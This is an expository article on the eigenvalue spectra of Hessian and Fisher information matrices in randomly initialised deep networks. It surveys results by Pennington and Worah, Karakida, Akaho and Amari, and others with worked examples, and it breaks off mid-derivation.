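# Eigenvalue spectra of the Hessian and Fisher information matrix in randomly initialised deep networks

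## What are the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, and what do their eigenvalues measure?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired values. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it describes how the loss curves around their current values. The Fisher information matrix, which comes from statistics, describes how strongly the outputs react to small parameter changes. For the squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of the Fisher matrix and a second term.

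Before training, the parameters are random numbers, so both matrices are random. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability theory that studies the eigenvalues of large random matrices, therefore applies to them. The eigenvalues limit the step size and largely determine how long training takes.

### A network with random weights

The networks in question are fully connected and feedforward. Their units sit in layers, and each unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer below. With h⁰ for the input vector x, layer l computes

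uˡ = Wˡhˡ⁻¹ + bˡ,  hˡ = φ(uˡ).

Here Wˡ is a matrix of weights, bˡ is a vector of biases, and φ is the activation function, for instance tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. The network has L layers of weights. The last layer does not apply φ, so its C values are the outputs f₁, …, f_C. The vector θ contains all P weights and biases.

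Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, use a random initialisation close to usual practice. They draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w² divided by the number of units that feed into the layer, and each bias from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². The division keeps the size of the signals from growing with the number of inputs. A unit with M inputs sums M random terms, each with variance σ_w²/M times a squared signal, so the variance of the sum is σ_w² times the average squared signal.

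If all layer widths are fixed multiples of one width scale M, the number of parameters P grows like M², and α denotes the ratio P/M² for large M. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output has L = 3 and M = 1,000. It has 2,001,000 weights and 2,001 biases, so P = 2,003,001 and α is approximately 2.

### How the Hessian splits in two

Let the training set hold N inputs x(n) with desired outputs, or labels, y(n). Write f_k(n) for the k-th output on the n-th input, and r_k(n) = f_k(n) − y_k(n) for the prediction error. The squared loss is

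E(θ) = (1/2N) Σₙ Σₖ r_k(n)².

Differentiating once gives ∇E = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ r_k(n) ∇f_k(n). In the second differentiation the product rule applies, because both the error and the gradient depend on θ. The derivative of the error is ∇f_k(n) again, and so

H = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ ∇f_k(n) ∇f_k(n)ᵀ + (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ r_k(n) ∇²f_k(n).

The first sum is the Fisher matrix F, an average of outer products of output gradients. The second is the residual term, which multiplies each error by the curvature of the network function. The labels appear only in the residual term.

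F can also be derived from a probability model. Suppose each label is Gaussian, with mean f_k and variance one. The gradient of the log-probability of a label vector y is then Σₖ (y_k − f_k) ∇f_k. The Fisher information is the average outer product of this gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the model. Under the model, the differences y_k − f_k are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the cross terms average to zero, leaving Σₖ ∇f_k ∇f_kᵀ. Averaging over the N inputs gives F.

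Karakida and colleagues call this matrix the "empirical" Fisher information matrix because it averages over real inputs rather than the whole input distribution. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that many machine-learning papers use the same name for a different matrix, which also uses the real labels in place of labels from the model. With the squared loss and one output, this second matrix weights each outer product ∇f∇fᵀ by the squared error on that sample. It is therefore zero when the network fits its data perfectly, whereas F at that point equals the full Hessian. James Martens had already argued in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the version with real labels is much less useful as a curvature matrix. From here on, F averages over real inputs but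 does not use real labels.

H and F are equal when every prediction error is zero. They are also equal, whatever the errors, when the model is linear in its parameters, because ∇²f is then zero. Kunstner and colleagues bound the difference between H and F by a quantity that shrinks with the errors. These results are of little use at a random initialisation, where the outputs are unrelated to the labels and the errors are as large as the signals. A result about F at initialisation therefore does not automatically hold for H.

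### Eigenvalues as curvature

Let v be an eigenvector of H of length one, with eigenvalue λ. For a small step ε along v,

E(θ + εv) ≈ E(θ) + ε v·∇E + ½λε².

When λ is large and positive, the loss curves sharply upwards along v. When λ is near zero, the loss has almost no curvature in that direction. When λ is negative, the loss curves downwards, so its average after equal small steps forwards and backwards along v is lower than its value at the starting point.

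The eigenvalues of F can be interpreted without reference to a loss. If v is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, a step of length ε along v changes the outputs by a squared amount of about λε², summed over the outputs and averaged over the inputs. This amount cannot be negative, so F has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative eigenvalue of H must therefore come from the residual term, which is presumably why *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls that term the "non-convex contribution".

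Two parameters are enough to see all of this. Take one input, one hidden unit with φ(u) = u, and one output, without biases, so that f(x) = w₂w₁x. Set w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and use the single training input x = 1. The output is 2 and its gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (2, 1). Writing matrices row by row,

F = [4, 2; 2, 1], with eigenvalues 5 and 0.

If the label is 2, the error is zero and H = F. A step of length 0.1 along the eigenvector (2, 1)/√5 raises the loss from 0 to 0.0259, close to the predicted ½ · 5 · 0.01 = 0.025. A step of the same length along (1, −2)/√5 raises it to only 0.000008. That direction is flat because increasing one weight and reducing the other in proportion leaves the product w₁w₂, and therefore the function, unchanged.

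Now change the label to 1. F stays the same, but the error is 1, and the residual term is [0, 1; 1, 0], with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The Hessian becomes [4, 3; 3, 1], with eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85. The flat direction has given way to one of downward curvature, and the large eigenvalue has moved only a little. (A label of 4 would have given [4, 0; 0, 1] and no negative eigenvalue, so the sign of the error matters as well as its size.)

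The eigenvalues affect training through gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η from the parameters. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, work this out for a quadratic loss. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, and the same η applies in every direction, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. In the example with label 2, the limit is 0.4. At η = 0.1, a small distance along the steep direction halves with each step, and at η = 0.5 it grows by half and changes sign. If η is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, the number of steps needed along the slowest direction is on the order of the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest non-zero one.

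### The dual matrix

For the network with two million parameters, F has about 4 × 10¹² entries. Nobody needs to compute them. Put the gradients ∇f_k(n) side by side as the columns of a matrix B, with P rows and CN columns. Then

F = BBᵀ/N, and the dual matrix is F* = BᵀB/N.

F* has only CN rows and columns, and its entries are inner products between gradients on different inputs (or for different outputs), divided by N. Suppose F*u = λu with λ and u non-zero. Multiplying by B gives BBᵀ(Bu)/N = λBu. Bu is not zero, because BᵀBu = Nλu is not zero, so Bu is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. The same argument with B and Bᵀ exchanged shows that every non-zero eigenvalue of F is also an eigenvalue of F*. Linearly independent eigenvectors remain independent in both directions, so the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues with the same multiplicities.

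F therefore has at most CN non-zero eigenvalues. With N = 100 samples, the example network has at most 100, and at least 2,002,901 of its eigenvalues are zero, whatever the activation function and weights. F can have fewer than CN non-zero eigenvalues. If the two-parameter network has a second input, x = 3, its gradient there is (6, 3), which is parallel to the first, so the 2 × 2 dual matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 25. Karakida and colleagues use the dual matrix in both their proofs and their simulations.

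F* also determines how the outputs change during training. If gradient descent takes very small steps, θ moves at the rate −∇E = −Br/N, where r is the vector of all prediction errors. The outputs then move at the rate −BᵀBr/N = −F*r. As long as F* stays roughly constant, an error pattern along an eigenvector of F* decays at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. The matrix BᵀB, without the factor 1/N, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which most authors define with rescaled weights so that its entries stay finite in wide networks.

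### Tools from random matrix theory

The eigenvalues of a matrix with two million of them are best described statistically, by their spectral density ρ(λ), which is their histogram scaled to a total area of one. For many kinds of random matrix, this density approaches a fixed curve as the matrix grows, so it is nearly the same for every random draw of a large matrix.

However, a density can hide the most important eigenvalues. If 9,999 of 10,000 eigenvalues are zero and one is 100, their mean is 0.01 and the mean of their squares is 1, but a plot of the density would show only a spike at zero, because the single large eigenvalue carries a ten-thousandth of the area. Theorists therefore treat the bulk, the mass of eigenvalues that lie together, separately from the outliers, the few that lie far above it.

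To calculate a density, theorists usually go through its Stieltjes transform, the average of 1/(z − λᵢ) over all P eigenvalues:

G(z) = (1/P) Σᵢ 1/(z − λᵢ).

The argument z of G(z) is a complex number. Just above the real axis, at z = λ + iε, each eigenvalue λᵢ adds a narrow bump to −Im G/π, centred at λᵢ with width ε and area 1/P. As ε shrinks to zero, the sum of these bumps becomes ρ(λ). G(z) is useful because it also equals the trace of (zI − A)⁻¹ divided by P, and for many random matrices A this trace satisfies a short algebraic equation.

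The simplest case is a symmetric matrix of size n whose entries are independent, apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and variance s²/n. As n grows, G satisfies s²G² − zG + 1 = 0. The solution contains the square root of z² − 4s², which is imaginary for real z between −2s and 2s, and the recipe above gives

ρ(λ) = √(4s² − λ²) / (2πs²).

This is the semicircle law. It gives positive and negative eigenvalues equal weight, which makes it a natural first guess for a residual term. However, the law assumes independent entries, and *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) stresses that real systems typically lack this independence. The entries of ∇²f, for instance, all depend on the same weights. Random matrix theory does seem to apply to real networks locally. The thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*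 (2023) reports that real networks follow the universal statistics of random matrices on the scale of neighbouring eigenvalues, but this does not determine the overall shape of the density.

F calls for another law, because it is a product of a matrix with its own transpose. Let X have d rows and N columns of independent entries with mean zero and variance v, and let c = d/N. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that for large d and N the non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ/N fill the interval from v(1 − √c)² to v(1 + √c)², with density

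ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πvcλ),

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends. If c exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. For v = 1 and four samples per dimension, the interval runs from 0.25 to 2.25. With four dimensions per sample it runs from 1 to 9, and three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero.

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla found that this law is exact for a single linear unit with random inputs. Its Hessian is XXᵀ/N, with the inputs as the columns of X, and simulations with 200 input dimensions already matched the predicted curve. They also found that if the inputs have a nonzero mean m, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and grows in proportion to the input dimension d, while the bulk does not move. With unlimited samples and input variance v, this eigenvalue equals dm² + v, which for d = 1,000, m = 0.5 and v = 1 comes to 251, against 1 for all the others. It is so large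 because every off-diagonal entry of the matrix then equals m², and these entries add up along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). They concluded that one should subtract the mean from the inputs, and used the same reasoning to explain why tanh units, whose outputs can be negative, trained faster in practice than units with outputs between 0 and 1.

H is the sum of F and a residual term, and the eigenvalues of a sum generally depend on how the eigenvectors of the two matrices are oriented relative to each other, as well as on their eigenvalues. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has the same eigenvalues as the one with entries 0 and 1, but adding the first matrix to itself gives eigenvalues 2 and 0, while adding it to the second gives 1 and 1. Free independence is a condition under which the relative orientation is random enough that it no longer affects the spectrum of the sum. Two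 matrices A and B are free if, for every product that alternates between polynomials in A and polynomials in B, each shifted to have trace zero, the trace divided by the matrix size tends to zero as the matrices grow. The spectral density of A + B then depends only on the densities of A and B, and can be computed by adding their R transforms. If two large, free matrices each have half their eigenvalues at 0 and half at 1, the eigenvalues of their sum spread over the whole interval from 0 to 2, with density 1/(π√(λ(2 − λ))). Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, use tools of this kind to approximate the spectrum of the Hessian. In an actual network, F and the residual term may not be free, because both depend on the same weights and data.

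### Two ways of growing large

All these laws hold in a limit, and the literature on random networks uses two. In the first, the width M goes to infinity while the number of samples N, the number of outputs C and the depth L stay fixed. The dual matrix stays CN by CN. Each of its entries is a sum over many units, so after division by M it converges to a fixed value, which theorists compute from layer-wise averages called order parameters. The problem then reduces to finding the eigenvalues of a small matrix with known entries. In the second, the proportional limit, M and N grow together at a fixed ratio. The dual matrix grows too, and its eigenvalues can form a continuous bulk.

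The Marchenko–Pastur law shows that in the proportional limit, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/N stay spread out even though its individual entries settle down. For example, when d = 1,000, N = 4,000 and v = 1, each off-diagonal entry is typically about 0.016 in size and the diagonal entries are all close to 1. The matrix therefore looks like the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1, but its eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Each of the million entries deviates only slightly from the identity, and each deviation vanishes in the limit, but their combined effect on the spectrum does not. If d stayed fixed while N grew, the spectrum would shrink to the single point 1.

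### The spectra that called for a theory

Measurements came long before most of this theory. Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Efficient Backprop*, reported a few very large Hessian eigenvalues, "big killers" that force the learning rate down. Computing a full spectrum remained feasible only for small networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, did it exactly for networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and found most eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed the spectrum of a network with about 5,000 parameters, both at a random initial point and after training. They attributed the many eigenvalues near zero to an excess of parameters over samples, the same counting argument that limits the rank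 of F. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the digit network with ten hidden units had only 7,960 parameters, while 1,000 images with ten outputs each allow up to 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues. Pixels that are blank in every image presumably account for some of the zeros. But neither blank pixels nor a count of samples predicts how large the few big eigenvalues should be, or how they should change with width and depth, and as late as 2019 Karakida and colleagues knew of no theory that did.

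## What is the exact Fisher spectrum of a network with one hidden layer?

Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, derived the exact limiting spectral density of F for a network with M inputs, M hidden units and M outputs. The network has no biases and computes f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x). All weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/M, and all input components are independent standard Gaussians. F averages over the whole input distribution, and then M goes to infinity. With M = 1,000, this network has two million parameters, about as many as the example network above, but it has 1,000 outputs instead of one.

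The theorem applies only if the activation function averages to zero over a standard Gaussian input. This rules out the plain ReLU, whose average is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, but not a "shifted ReLU" with that constant subtracted.

Because the parameters form two matrices, F has a 2 × 2 block structure:

F = [F₁₁, F₁₂; F₁₂ᵀ, F₂₂].

The block F₁₁ contains products of first-layer gradients, F₂₂ contains products of second-layer gradients, and F₁₂ contains products of gradients from the two layers. The derivative of output i with respect to the weight from input b to hidden unit a is (W₂)ᵢₐ φ′(uₐ) x_b, and its derivative with respect to the weight from hidden unit a to output i is φ(uₐ). The same random weights therefore appear throughout F, so the standard laws for matrices with independent entries don't apply. Pennington and Bahri's approximation of the Hessian avoids a similar difficulty by assuming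 free independence. The 2018 derivation works directly with moments, so it doesn't need that assumption.

### The linear network

The k-th moment mₖ is the average of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of Fᵏ divided by P. The moments determine the Stieltjes transform through the series G(z) = 1/z + m₁/z² + m₂/z³ + …, and the transform determines the density. The moment method expands the trace as a sum over matrix indices and keeps the terms that do not vanish for large M.

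For a single weight matrix W, for example, the second moment of WWᵀ is (1/M) Σ E[WᵢₐWⱼₐWⱼ_bWᵢ_b], summed over all four indices. The average of a product of independent Gaussians with mean zero vanishes unless the factors pair off. The terms with i = j contribute 1, and those with a = b contribute another 1. The remaining, crossed pairing requires both i = j and a = b, so it contributes only 1/M, which vanishes in the limit. The second moment is therefore 2. For higher moments, too, only the pairings without crossings survive, and the number of these is given by the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. These are the moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law for a square matrix, whose density extends from 0 to 4.

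Now let φ(u) = u. The network computes W₂W₁x, and small weight changes alter the product W₂W₁ by W₂δW₁ + δW₂W₁. It follows that the non-zero eigenvalues of F are those of the map

Δ ↦ W₂W₂ᵀΔ + ΔW₁ᵀW₁

on M × M matrices. These are all the sums s + t of an eigenvalue s of W₂W₂ᵀ and an eigenvalue t of W₁ᵀW₁. There are M² such sums, and since s and t each go up to 4, the upper edge of the spectrum is at 8. The other M² eigenvalues of F, exactly half of the total, are zero. With catⱼ for the j-th Catalan number and cat₀ = 1, the moments are

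mₖ = ½ Σⱼ (k choose j) catⱼ catₖ₋ⱼ,

so m₁ = 1 and m₂ = ½(2 + 2 + 2) = 3. (The formula in the paper lacks the factor ½, which the zero eigenvalues require.) Summing the series gives a density in terms of elliptic integrals. It starts at 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 just above zero and falls to nothing at 8.

The zero eigenvalues come from a symmetry. Replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible M × M matrix A, leaves the function unchanged. A has M² free entries, so there are M² independent directions in which the outputs do not change. The flat direction in the two-parameter example is the case M = 1.

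### What a nonlinear activation changes

For a nonlinear φ, the calculation becomes a long exercise in counting planar graphs and evaluating the Gaussian integrals that belong to them. Yet the activation function enters the result only through three numbers. With z a standard Gaussian variable,

η = E[φ(z)²],  η′ = E[φ′(z)²],  ζ = (E[φ′(z)])².

They are the mean squared activation, the mean squared slope, and the square of the mean slope. The theorem gives G(z) as a double integral over two rescaled Marchenko–Pastur laws, and a little algebra turns this integral into a simple recipe. Draw s and t independently from the Marchenko–Pastur law on the interval from 0 to 4, and form the matrix

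[η′ − ζ + ζs, ζ√(st); ζ√(st), η − ζ + ζt].

The two eigenvalues of this matrix, taken over all draws, have exactly the limiting density of F. In the linear case, η = η′ = ζ = 1, and the eigenvalues are s + t and 0, as before. In general, the nonlinearity scales the linear network's spectrum by ζ and adds η′ − ζ to the first layer's diagonal entry and η − ζ to the second's. In *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, Benigni and Paquette (2025) observe that the nonlinearity acts as "linear + noise" in nearly every random-matrix model of this type.

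The edges of the spectrum follow from the extreme values of s and t. The smallest eigenvalue occurs at t = 0 and the largest at s = t = 4:

λ_min = η − ζ,

λ_max = ½[η + η′ + 6ζ + √((η′ − η)² + 64ζ²)].

Expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, shows why λ_min is positive for every nonlinear activation. Let pₖ be the mean square of the degree-k part. Since φ averages to zero, it has no constant part, so η = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, η′ = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, and ζ = p₁. The difference η − ζ is the mean square of the nonlinear part of φ, so it is zero only if φ is linear. A nonlinear φ breaks the symmetry that makes half of the eigenvalues zero in the linear case.

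For the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve similar to tanh, the mean square of erf(z) is (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465, the mean slope is 2/√(3π) ≈ 0.651, and the mean squared slope is 4/(π√5) ≈ 0.569. Rescaling the function so that η = 1 gives η′ = 1.226 and ζ = 0.914. The smallest eigenvalue is then 1 − 0.914 = 0.086 and the largest is ½(7.710 + 7.316) = 7.51, a ratio of about 87. In the linear network, the corresponding ratio grows without bound as M grows, because the smallest non-zero eigenvalue approaches zero.

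Pennington and Worah also find two peaks in the density, at η − ζ and η′ − ζ, which for the error function are 0.086 and 0.312. They describe the peaks as delta functions, meaning that a positive fraction of all eigenvalues takes exactly these values. Their formula seems to imply only that the density diverges at the peaks, without a positive fraction of the eigenvalues lying exactly there. The Marchenko–Pastur density on the interval from 0 to 4 grows like 1/√t near zero, and the density of F diverges in the same way at the two peaks. Delta peaks arise only if φ is linear, in which case both lie at zero, or if φ has no linear part.

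In simulations at width 128, the measured histogram lay close to the predicted curve. Agreement was worst near the lower edge, where the histogram approached the prediction slowly as width increased from 16 to 128, so estimates of the smallest eigenvalues from small networks can be inaccurate. λ_min and λ_max are edges of a density, so a few outlying eigenvalues may lie beyond them.

### Conditioning and the best activation function

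The first two moments are

m₁ = ½(η + η′),  m₂ = ½(η² + η′² + 4ζ²).

Pennington and Worah use the ratio m₂/m₁² as a measure of conditioning. It equals 1 if all eigenvalues are the same and grows as they spread out. Unlike λ_max/λ_min, it stays finite when some eigenvalues are zero. For four activation functions, all scaled to η = 1, the formulas give:

| Activation | η′ | ζ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | m₂/m₁² |
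|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Error function | 1.226 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.467 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| Optimal | 1.923 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 2.25 | 1.105 |

The linear function has the worst ratio of all. The best is that of

φ(x) = (x + √6(x² − 1))/√13,

which is almost purely quadratic. A ratio of exactly 1 would require ζ = 0 and η′ = η, but a function without a linear part has η′ of at least 2η, because each Hermite component enters η′ multiplied by its degree. The optimum is a compromise: one thirteenth of the mean square is linear and the rest quadratic. Dropping the linear part altogether would cost very little, since the ratio would rise only to 10/9 ≈ 1.11. Pennington and Worah warn that the function grows too quickly for large inputs to be of much practical use, and they suggest searching for better-behaved functions,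 for instance among those that level off.

Pennington and Worah then tested whether the ratio m₂/m₁² predicts how well gradient descent works. They gave a "student" network of width 128 the same initial weights as a "teacher" network. The student's targets were the teacher's outputs on 131,072 random inputs, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10⁻³. They then updated the student with a single gradient step, using the step size that reduced the loss most. They repeated this with error functions of adjustable steepness and with shifted ReLUs that had an adjustable slope for negative inputs. For both families of activation functions, the loss reduction closely followed the ratio.

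One can work out in advance that it should. At the starting point the prediction errors consist of noise alone and are tiny, so H is practically equal to F. For a quadratic loss and noise of standard deviation ε, the best single step reduces the summed loss by about

½ε²P · m₁²/m₂.

Here P = 32,768, so the reduction is about 0.0164 divided by the ratio. For a network without zero eigenvalues, 0.0164 is also the largest reduction that any change of the weights could achieve, because the rest of the noise is impossible to fit. One step achieves about 42% of the possible reduction with the error function, 57% with the shifted ReLU and 90% with the optimal function. The experiment therefore confirms the two moments at a realistic width. It is weak evidence about ordinary training, which starts far from a minimum, where the residual term matters. Ordinary training also takes many steps, and the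 smallest eigenvalues determine how long it lasts.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

One NIPS referee of the 2018 paper called its assumptions very constrained and said it lacked simulations in which they fail. The assumptions about the number of outputs and the amount of data matter a great deal.

With C outputs instead of M, and the same weight variances, the diagonal entries of F₁₁ average η′C/M, since each hidden unit influences the loss through only C weights of variance 1/M. If C stays fixed, this average goes to zero as the network widens. Because F₁₁ accounts for nearly all of the parameters, the spectrum for the error function can then no longer have a lower edge of 0.086. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, studied networks with one output at a point where the student's weights equal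 the teacher's, so that H = F. For a linear network with d inputs, they proved that there are only d non-zero eigenvalues, each again a sum, here of the squared length of W₂ and an eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁. With the error function, they always found a matrix of full rank, but as the network grew, most of its eigenvalues moved towards zero and only as many as there are hidden units stayed in place. A nonlinear activation thus still removes the exact zeros, but it no longer keeps the eigenvalues away from zero.

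With limited data, some eigenvalues can again be exactly zero, because F has at most CN non-zero eigenvalues. For the square network, F therefore needs at least 2M samples to reach full rank. Benigni and Paquette study the corresponding threshold in a network with one output, when the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They prove that the limiting spectrum of the NTK results from applying a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law to the spectrum for unlimited data. In the simplest case, the activation function is odd and the output weights are ±1, so the bulk for unlimited data is a single value, proportional to η′ − ζ. With four parameters per sample, the eigenvalues spread from a quarter of this value to nine quarters of it, and with equal numbers of parameters and samples, the lower edge reaches zero. Their theorem requires the input components to be independent,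 with mean zero, equal variance and some control of the tails, but they need not be Gaussian.

### Clusters in ReLU networks

The same NIPS referee asked what happens when the input dimension d stays fixed while the hidden layer grows. *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi, 2021) has since given a detailed answer for the ReLU, in a more restricted model. The network has d Gaussian inputs, M hidden units and one output. The hidden weights are random, with variance 1/M, and stay fixed, so only the M output weights are parameters. F is therefore an M × M matrix, corresponding to the block F₂₂ above, and H = F because the outputs are linear in these parameters.

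Let wᵢ be the vector of weights into hidden unit i, and θ the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ. Averaging the product of the two units' outputs over all inputs gives

Fᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖ [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/(2π)
 = ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖ [1/(2π) + (cos θ)/4 + (cos²θ)/(4π) + …].

The constant term has rank one. The term in cos θ has rank d, because ‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖cos θ is an inner product of d-dimensional vectors. The term in cos²θ involves all products of two input weights. For large M, these terms have nearly orthogonal eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues form clusters. In the table, Wₗᵢ is the weight from input l to hidden unit i. The last column lists the function of the input that the network computes when its output weights equal the eigenvector. Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi (2025) derived these functions for infinite width in *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information*.

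| i-th entry of the eigenvector, up to scale | Number of eigenvalues | Approximate value | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖wᵢ‖ | 1 | (2d + 1)/(4π) | ‖x‖ |
| Wₗᵢ | d | 1/4 | xₗ |
| WⱼᵢWₖᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ | d(d + 1)/2 − 1 | 1/(2π(d + 2)) | xⱼxₖ/‖x‖ |

The last row has one fewer eigenvalue than there are products because the vectors with j = k must have their component along the top row's eigenvector removed. The 2021 paper gave 1/(2πd) for the smallest of these values. Takeishi and Takeuchi (2024), in *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, refined it to 1/(2π(d + 2)) by choosing a set of vectors closer to orthonormal.

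With d = 10 and M = 10,000, there is one eigenvalue near 1.67, ten near 0.25 and 54 near 0.013. For every d, these three clusters make up a fraction ½ + 3/(2π) of the trace, or 97.7%. Here the other 9,935 eigenvalues make up the rest. Gradient descent fits the dependence on ‖x‖ first, then the linear functions, and takes more than 100 times as long to fit the products as to fit the dependence on ‖x‖. Takeishi and Takeuchi used the concentration of the trace to bound the prediction error of a suitable estimator. The bound's leading term grows with d² but not with the number of parameters.

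These values are approximations for finite M. The proof guarantees them with high probability only if M is large compared with d⁴, but numerical calculations with 10,000 hidden units showed clear clusters even for d = 50. Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* that, in the infinite-width limit, the functions in the table are exact eigenfunctions of the NTK for this model once they are made orthogonal. The eigenvalue 1/4 is then also exact, and they bound the errors of the other two. The clusters depend on the input distribution being the same in every direction. Finite data also disturb them. For d = 10, Ho and colleagues found that the eigenvalues deviated from the predictions by up to about 20% with 1,000 samples and about 50% with 100.

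The largest eigenvalue is isolated because the hidden units have nonzero mean outputs. A ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs has mean output ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π), and the constant term in the expansion of Fᵢⱼ is exactly the product of two such means. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla found the same effect for inputs with a nonzero mean, one layer lower. For d = 1,000, the largest eigenvalue is about 159, compared with 0.25 for the next cluster. Subtracting each unit's mean output would reduce this eigenvalue to about 0.08.

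## What did Karakida, Akaho and Amari find for networks of any depth?

Pennington and Worah derived a complete density, but only for one hidden layer, with as many outputs as hidden units and unlimited data. Karakida, Akaho and Amari instead calculated three quantities: the mean eigenvalue of F, the mean squared eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue. Their results apply to networks with any fixed number of layers, nearly any activation function and any number of samples N. They keep the number of outputs C fixed while the input dimension M₀ and the hidden widths M₁, M₂, … grow in proportion to M. They also assume that the components of each input are independent standard Gaussians.

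They call these statistics "universal" because the same formulas cover all such networks. The depth, the activation function and the initial variances affect the eigenvalues only through α and two constants, κ₁ and κ₂, which a short program can compute layer by layer.

### The order parameters

The output of any single unit in a random network is unpredictable, but an average over a wide layer hardly changes from one draw of the weights to the next. Such averages are the order parameters, a term from statistical physics. Two of them describe the signals that travel forwards:

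q̂₁ˡ = (1/Mₗ) Σᵢ hᵢˡ(n)²,

q̂₂ˡ = (1/Mₗ) Σᵢ hᵢˡ(n) hᵢˡ(m), with n ≠ m.

Here hᵢˡ(n) is the output of unit i in layer l for the n-th input. The quantity q̂₁ˡ measures the strength of the signal from one input, and q̂₂ˡ measures the overlap between the signals from two different inputs. At the input layer, q̂₁⁰ = 1 and q̂₂⁰ = 0, because independent Gaussian vectors with many components are nearly orthogonal.

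To get from one layer to the next, hold the outputs of layer l − 1 fixed. As a sum of independent Gaussian terms, uᵢˡ is then itself Gaussian, with variance

q₁ˡ = σ_w² q̂₁ˡ⁻¹ + σ_b².

Two inputs pass through the same weights and the same bias, so their values of uᵢˡ are correlated, with covariance

q₂ˡ = σ_w² q̂₂ˡ⁻¹ + σ_b².

Different units have different weights, which makes them independent of each other, and the average over a wide layer approaches an expectation:

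q̂₁ˡ = E[φ(u)²],  q̂₂ˡ = E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance q₁ˡ and covariance q₂ˡ.

The other two order parameters describe the derivatives that backpropagation carries from the output down to the lower layers. Let δᵢˡ be the derivative of one network output with respect to uᵢˡ. By the chain rule,

δᵢˡ = φ′(uᵢˡ) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹ δⱼˡ⁺¹.

In a hidden layer each δᵢˡ is of order 1/√M, so the useful quantities are sums over the layer, without division by the width:

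q̃₁ˡ = Σᵢ δᵢˡ(n)²,  q̃₂ˡ = Σᵢ δᵢˡ(n) δᵢˡ(m).

Both equal 1 at the output layer, because the output is uᴸ itself. They then follow recurrences that run downwards:

q̃₁ˡ = σ_w² q̃₁ˡ⁺¹ E[φ′(u)²],  q̃₂ˡ = σ_w² q̃₂ˡ⁺¹ E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)].

Karakida and colleagues took both sets of recurrences from earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derived the backward set for a single input in *Deep Information Propagation*, to explain why gradients vanish or explode in deep networks. Their derivation needs an assumption about the weights, which is harmless here for reasons given below. The expectations have closed forms for ReLU, linear and error-function networks, but other activation functions need one- and two-dimensional numerical integrals.

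### From gradients to κ₁ and κ₂

The weight from unit j in layer l − 1 to unit i in layer l has the derivative δᵢˡ hⱼˡ⁻¹, a product of one backward and one forward signal. When one multiplies the gradients for two inputs and sums over all weights of a layer, the double sum splits into two factors:

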